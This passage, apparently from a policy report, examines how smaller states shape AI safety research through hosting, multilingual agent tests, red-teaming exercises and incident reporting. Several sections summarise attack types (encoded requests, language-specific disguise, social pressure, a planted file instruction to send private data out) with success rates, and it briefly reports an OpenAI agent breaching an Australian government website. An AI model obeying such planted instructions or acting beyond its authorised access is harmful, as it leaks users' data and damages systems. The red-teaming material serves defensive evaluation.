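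If UNDP is right, the people who see the problems first are far from the people who write research agendas. A ministry might want to check a benefits chatbot after every update with 200 questions in the local language, under a contract that lets it suspend the service if the chatbot gets more than ten wrong. If an update raises the error rate from 2%, where it was at purchase, to 5%, the chatbot will still pass about 58% of the time. Many governments would benefit from better designs for small, cheap tests, but a laboratory that can run a million questions has little need to invent them.

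UNDP also argues that small states run into AI's practical limits early because they have less capacity to absorb mistakes. Confirming this would require a comparison with larger countries. If the claim is true, scientists who don't hear from small states are missing early warnings that would be useful elsewhere.

### Rival groupings

Small countries have the most influence where every state has a vote. The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) notes that they make up the majority of UN members and depend on rules-based cooperation because they have limited military and economic power. But much of the new AI diplomacy happens in groups led by one great power, or between two great powers.

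China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reported its founding a year later. No G7 or EU member signed, according to *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (The Business Times). Signatories have since risen to 38, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, which lists joint scientific projects and coordinating national AI strategies among WAICO's tasks.

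The United States leads Pax Silica, an alliance formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* reported that it had 24 members. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told The National that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not something to restrict (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

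On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a further declaration proposing five working groups. Judging by the list in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), only the group on security and resilience is close to safety research. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the network of safety institutes, so the declaration mostly gave another forum to governments that already had one.

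A smaller state has to find someone to attend each of these new forums, and joining one may annoy the sponsor of the other. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that WAICO has been described as a competitor to Pax Silica, though Kazakhstan has joined both. Singapore signed the first Pax Silica declaration, and its government told parliament in September that it was still considering an invitation to WAICO. MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no position on either, so each of the region's smaller countries must decide alone.

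WAICO may also give some countries a say they lack elsewhere. Laos, for example, has no seat on the Singapore committee but is a founding member of WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that Iran used WAICO's first summit to call for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries. Such access would directly address two of the obstacles, but so far it is only a request. It is too early to know how much say the smaller members will have in an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

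Other countries have no seat when the United States and China hold bilateral talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the presidents' November meeting, the US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If the two governments also agree on which risks to measure, their choice will probably steer research in many other countries. People working in the United States and China already hold nine of the 14 seats on the Singapore committee.

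A broader process might have to proceed without American support. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Officials who distrust international regulation may also be wary of a shared research agenda, even though it isn't regulation.

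### Do smaller states lose much by being absent?

There is a good case that smaller states don't need to shape the agenda. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is as dangerous in Fiji as in the United States, and a safeguard that works in one country will mostly work in the other. Fiji also benefits from an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, though it didn't help negotiate it. Song and colleagues point out that no country gains from AI incidents, so large countries have their own reasons to fund work that protects small ones. On this view, a poor country should let others pay for safety research and spend its own money on needs such as nurses.

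The argument is convincing for risks that come mainly from the model itself. Three of the seven policy areas in the 2026 Consensus fit that description fairly well: biological and chemical security, open-weight models, and loss of control. A scientist from a smaller state might have useful ideas about any of them, but her country's interests would rarely differ from other countries'.

The other four areas (cyber misuse, child safety, mental health, and AI agents in the economy) depend more on local conditions. In mental health, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in medicine. A trial in Boston might find that a chatbot is safe because it refers distressed users to a crisis line, but that result wouldn't carry over to a country without one. In cyber security, faster repair of software flaws is a priority, but a tool designed for 50 engineers may be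 useless to a government with two.

Smaller states therefore lose out less when topics are chosen than when solutions are designed. A topic such as multilingual testing can also stay on the Consensus's unranked list for years without anyone funding tests in Tetum or Tok Pisin.

### Which obstacles bind hardest?

Nobody appears to have measured the obstacles against one another, but imagining each one removed in turn suggests that the lack of specialists matters most. If the organisers of the next Singapore meeting offered Vanuatu a committee seat, it would change little without a specialist to fill it. Donated computing time would go unused for the same reason. But if Vanuatu had five safety researchers, they could test models in Bislama, run small experiments on open-weight models for a few hundred dollars and comment on the draft, even without a seat.

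Those five researchers still couldn't examine a frontier model before its release. Smaller states can do the least about this obstacle themselves, because companies abroad and the governments that regulate them decide who gets access. The shortage of computing power limits testing less than it seems to, though it rules out research that trains large models. Committee seats would be the easiest thing to change. The diplomatic obstacle is harder to judge, since WAICO and Pax Silica are both new and neither appears to have published a safety research agenda. If they publish competing ones, a ministry with three advisers will have to review both on top of its existing work.

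## By what routes have smaller states gained influence over the agenda?

Smaller states have gained the most influence over AI safety research by testing models in languages and settings that developers neglect. Hosting and diplomacy have also worked, but mainly for Singapore, Norway and Finland, which have small populations but are too rich to count as smaller states here. No route has yet given a country much influence over how frontier developers build their models.

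### Hosting the scientists

Singapore's great advantage as a host is that both American and Chinese researchers will come. China is outside the governments' network of safety institutes, but researchers from Chinese organisations sit on the committee for the Singapore Consensus. Singapore's ministers try to stay on good terms with both sides. Two days after Singapore backed the leaders' statement on frontier AI in September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, addressed a forum run by a group that promotes ties with China. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that he called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness".

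Singapore's neutrality helped, but American and Chinese scientists would probably have met anyway, as they already did at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singapore added a guest list that included developers and safety institutes, and a government agency with the staff to run a large meeting. It may find it harder to stay neutral now that it has joined the American-led Pax Silica and has yet to decide on China's WAICO.

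A host controls the invitations and much of the routine drafting. Staff of IMDA, the Singaporean agency, helped coordinate the writing in 2025, and Singapore gained seats on the committee in 2026. An official who sorts the comments of 100 scientists can affect the text in many small ways, for example by deciding which comments make the same point. But the host can't push its own views far, because the document would lose its value if the scientists disowned it.

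The 2026 edition's companion report on AI agents might reflect Singapore's influence as host, since Singapore had led an international test of agents and published the results six months earlier. But companies were selling agents around the world by then, which is enough to explain the scientists' interest. Only the drafts could show whether Singapore asked for the topic.

Hosting has more clearly given Singapore a document to use elsewhere. In October 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered the Consensus to other leaders as a foundation for their work. Few countries could copy this, since the same scientists have little reason to attend a second, similar meeting.

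### The network's test of agents

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it has helped design the network's tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

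In Singapore's part, two AI agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some requests were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing an instruction to send private data to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the organisers adapted the rest from public test sets.

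The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, since an agent could also fail a harmless task by using its tools wrongly. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only the larger model showed this difference. Each model ran only once in each language, so small differences are weak evidence.

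The more useful finding was that the two AI models used to grade the results disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the models were generally too lenient. A developer that relies on such a grader could therefore believe its agent is safer in Kiswahili than it is. The network could discover this only because its members had people who read the languages.

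### A closer look by Singapore and South Korea

The network's exercise led directly to another study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Agents in the network's test had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so the Singaporean and South Korean institutes each wrote six scenarios based on routine work to investigate the problem. In one, an agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of their previous meeting. The notes it works from mention that its own employer may sue the other company.

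Each institute ran all 12 scenarios ten times on each of three models with its own separately built software, for 720 runs in total. The researchers scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. Depending on the model, the software and the set of scenarios, only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

Building two sets of software proved worthwhile because they produced different results, and a government that saw only one might trust it too much. On Singapore's six scenarios, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs with Singapore's software but only 35% with South Korea's. It was fully safe in at least 98% of runs with either, so almost all of the difference came from mistakes in doing the tasks.

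Baek and colleagues used models that developers sell to customers through APIs, so a university in a smaller state could repeat the study without special access.

### Fourteen countries test the same applications

Other smaller states took part in a regional exercise in Singapore in January 2026. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries, including Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, practised red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They spent three hours trying to extract secrets from seven simulated AI applications, testing each in English and in a language of their own country. Three countries tested Malay, so the exercise covered 12 regional languages. The applications ran on either Google's Gemma or Singapore's SEA-LION.

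| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in the wording of a particular language | 48% | 59% |
| Asking for the secret in an altered or encoded form | 22% | 53% |
| Using authority, politeness or social customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA's conclusion that protection in regional languages is inadequate holds for two of the four types of attack, especially altered or encoded requests, but social attacks worked better in English. Using the same seven applications in both halves also weakens the comparison, because someone who solved one in the first half had an advantage in the second. Both models are small by current standards, so frontier models might do better.

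The exercise also showed why each country needs its own testers. Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness when testing in their own language, but the same approach worked less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. If that is typical, a developer can't test an application in one Southeast Asian language and assume it is safe in the others.

### Who has used the results?

The best evidence that this testing has influenced others is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body. It covers testing in many languages for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for cyberattacks. It links to an earlier multilingual test by the network and cites Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries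 got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the challenge included models from Anthropic and Meta, which may have interested developers more than tests of smaller models would have.

A citation doesn't prove that any developer changed its tests, and personal contact may have helped, since the Forum's head also sits on the committee for the Consensus. But work on stereotypes in Asian languages has at least become part of the companies' discussion of how to test for weapons risks, in which most of the countries involved would otherwise have had no say. CNA also reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI article on safety standards had highlighted Singapore's institute.

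### The Norwegian and Finnish statement

The leaders' statement of September 2026 shows how quickly a small country can gather support. At its launch on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the presidents of Kenya, Moldova and South Africa. By late October, leaders from 11 more countries, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, had endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

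In the clause most relevant to smaller states, the signatories ask governments and regional organisations to ensure that "countries across all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Specialists and the ability to test models are two of the main things these states lack. But the clause has no budget, deadline or named provider. A fund for training safety researchers in Kenya, or a promise by the British institute to test models for Moldova, would show that the signatories intend to act on it.

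The organisers avoided demands that might put off the great powers. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that they chose not to call for a pause in AI development. Finnish President Alexander Stubb wants the United States and China to join. He would like a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. Neither great power signed at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no technical thresholds.

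If governments created an inspection body, it would probably affect the research agenda, because inspectors would need tools to verify what a data centre is running. The Consensus already lists such tools as an area of mutual interest. So far, though, the statement has mostly led to more talks. Its organisers held an online meeting on 28 October with 22 countries and the Commission to discuss managing risks, building trust and developing common rules.

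Norway itself has since gained better access to expertise. On 12 November it agreed to explore closer cooperation with Britain, which hadn't signed the statement at its launch. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes sharing testing methods between the British institute and AI Norway. The September clause promises this kind of help to every region, but Norway is one of the world's richest countries.

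### Singapore's proposal on incidents

At the October meeting, Wong proposed a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participating countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, Wong compared the plan to aviation, where investigators also study near misses, and said users of AI see failures that developers' reports leave out.

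Shared categories for AI incidents matter for smaller states, because they have users even if they have no developers. Suppose ten countries each record 30 incidents a year, and two in each country involve an agent emailing a document to the wrong person. In one country, two such cases look like bad luck. Together, the ten countries have 20 cases out of 300, enough for researchers to look for a common cause. Without shared categories, one ministry might file its cases under privacy and another under software errors, and nobody would see the pattern.

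The pilot would also suit countries with few staff, since a short report takes less work than an evaluation. If governments keep the reports secret from scientists, the pilot might improve security without changing what scientists study.

Wong's proposal is more modest than Singapore's position at the UN a month earlier. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister said countries needed common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution. Wong advised against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture" and wanted to avoid duplicating existing work. Duplication is a real danger. The OECD is already developing a common framework for incident reports, and its secretary-general said in February that the framework might grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's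 *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, no other country appears to have publicly joined Singapore's pilot.

### The UN's scientific panel

Smaller states can expect a larger share of seats on the UN's panel than on the Singapore committee. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members are meant to be geographically balanced, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. American and Chinese citizens can therefore hold at most four seats, whereas people working in those two countries hold nine of the 14 seats on the Singapore committee.

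The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the UN's limit applies to nationality as well as affiliation. Members of the UN panel also serve as individuals, so a Kenyan member doesn't represent Kenya's government. Still, the limit forces the UN to look for experts in countries that organisers of a scientific meeting might overlook.

The panel published its first thematic brief by September 2026. Elbalad News reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including people from safety institutes and frontier developers. The panel is meant to assess evidence, so it is more like the International AI Safety Report than the Consensus. There is no sign yet that it has changed what any government funds.

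### Leicht's case against seeking leverage

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that countries outside the United States and China can't steer the development of frontier AI and should stop trying. He addresses AI safety advocates in "middle powers", a group that includes economies as large as the European Union. If he is right about middle powers, his argument applies even more strongly to the smaller states discussed here, such as Fiji.

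Leicht first argues that past attempts have failed. The EU's AI Act is the main example of a law meant to constrain foreign developers, but its enforcement has been repeatedly delayed. He expects companies to ask the US government for help as soon as a rule becomes a real burden. He also thinks the UN can't achieve anything on AI that a major power opposes. He argues that foreign rules worked best when officials could agree on them quietly, and that AI now gets too much political attention for that.

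He also believes these attempts do harm because they let American opponents dismiss AI safety as a European import and make safety advocates at home look as though they put a global mission ahead of their own country. The movement has limited people and money, so each treaty campaign takes some away from other work.

Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on making AI safe and useful at home. They could suffer from misuse early, because their governments pay less attention to AI and criminals see their rich populations as targets. They also can't tax American AI companies to help workers who lose their jobs. He therefore recommends work on defences against misuse and on national economic strategy. The work on misuse overlaps with the Consensus's chapter on societal resilience, so a government that took his advice would still be funding some of what the scientists recommend.

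### The reply, and how both views fare

Others think countries can gain influence by acting together. Digital Watch reports that Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that middle powers and developing countries can shape AI safety through pooled resources, market influence and new kinds of regulation. On this view, a company that may ignore one small customer cannot ignore a region with common rules.

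Southeast Asian governments have started to build such a group, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, set up in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship. But Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, warned at the same event that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Market influence also depends on a believable threat to keep a product out, and none of the countries in the cases above appears to have made one.

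The companies' recent behaviour mostly supports Leicht. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, Singapore and other countries asked the major developers to report incidents immediately. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said the companies had been cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). He explained that the companies have the technology and "countries have to work with them".

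Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it set no deadline, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported that OpenAI had identified the Australian breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox.

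Australia may do better. OpenAI is working with the Australian government on formal reporting rules and says governments should set their own deadlines. Australia has a larger market than most smaller states and is preparing a law with penalties, which fits Donahoe's argument. But OpenAI also had a serious mistake to make up for, so the law may not explain its cooperation. Even if the law does explain it, Australia has gained influence over what a developer discloses, which is much less than influence over how the developer builds its models.

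Leicht's advice leaves out a government's need for some leverage over foreign developers, even for purely domestic aims. A government can't deploy AI safely at home if it learns about a breach three months late. Countries can depend less on developers for this information by improving their own monitoring, as Singapore's ministers have urged, but the developer will often learn of a breach first.

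The joint tests fit partly on each side of the dispute. When Cambodian testers look for leaks in Khmer, they are doing the domestic work that Leicht recommends, because Cambodians will use such applications whoever builds them. The results can also reach people abroad, as when the developers' industry body cited Singapore's first challenge. Nobody had to threaten a company or persuade the US government. Influence over research is easier to get than influence over development, because scientists and companies can use a good test without giving anything up.

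Testing also addresses Leicht's worry about a shortage of people better than diplomacy does. Each of the 14 institutes in the regional exercise sent about six people for three days, or roughly 18 person-days. A ministry with three advisers couldn't spare six people, but a university might, and they would learn how to test the next chatbot their government buys.
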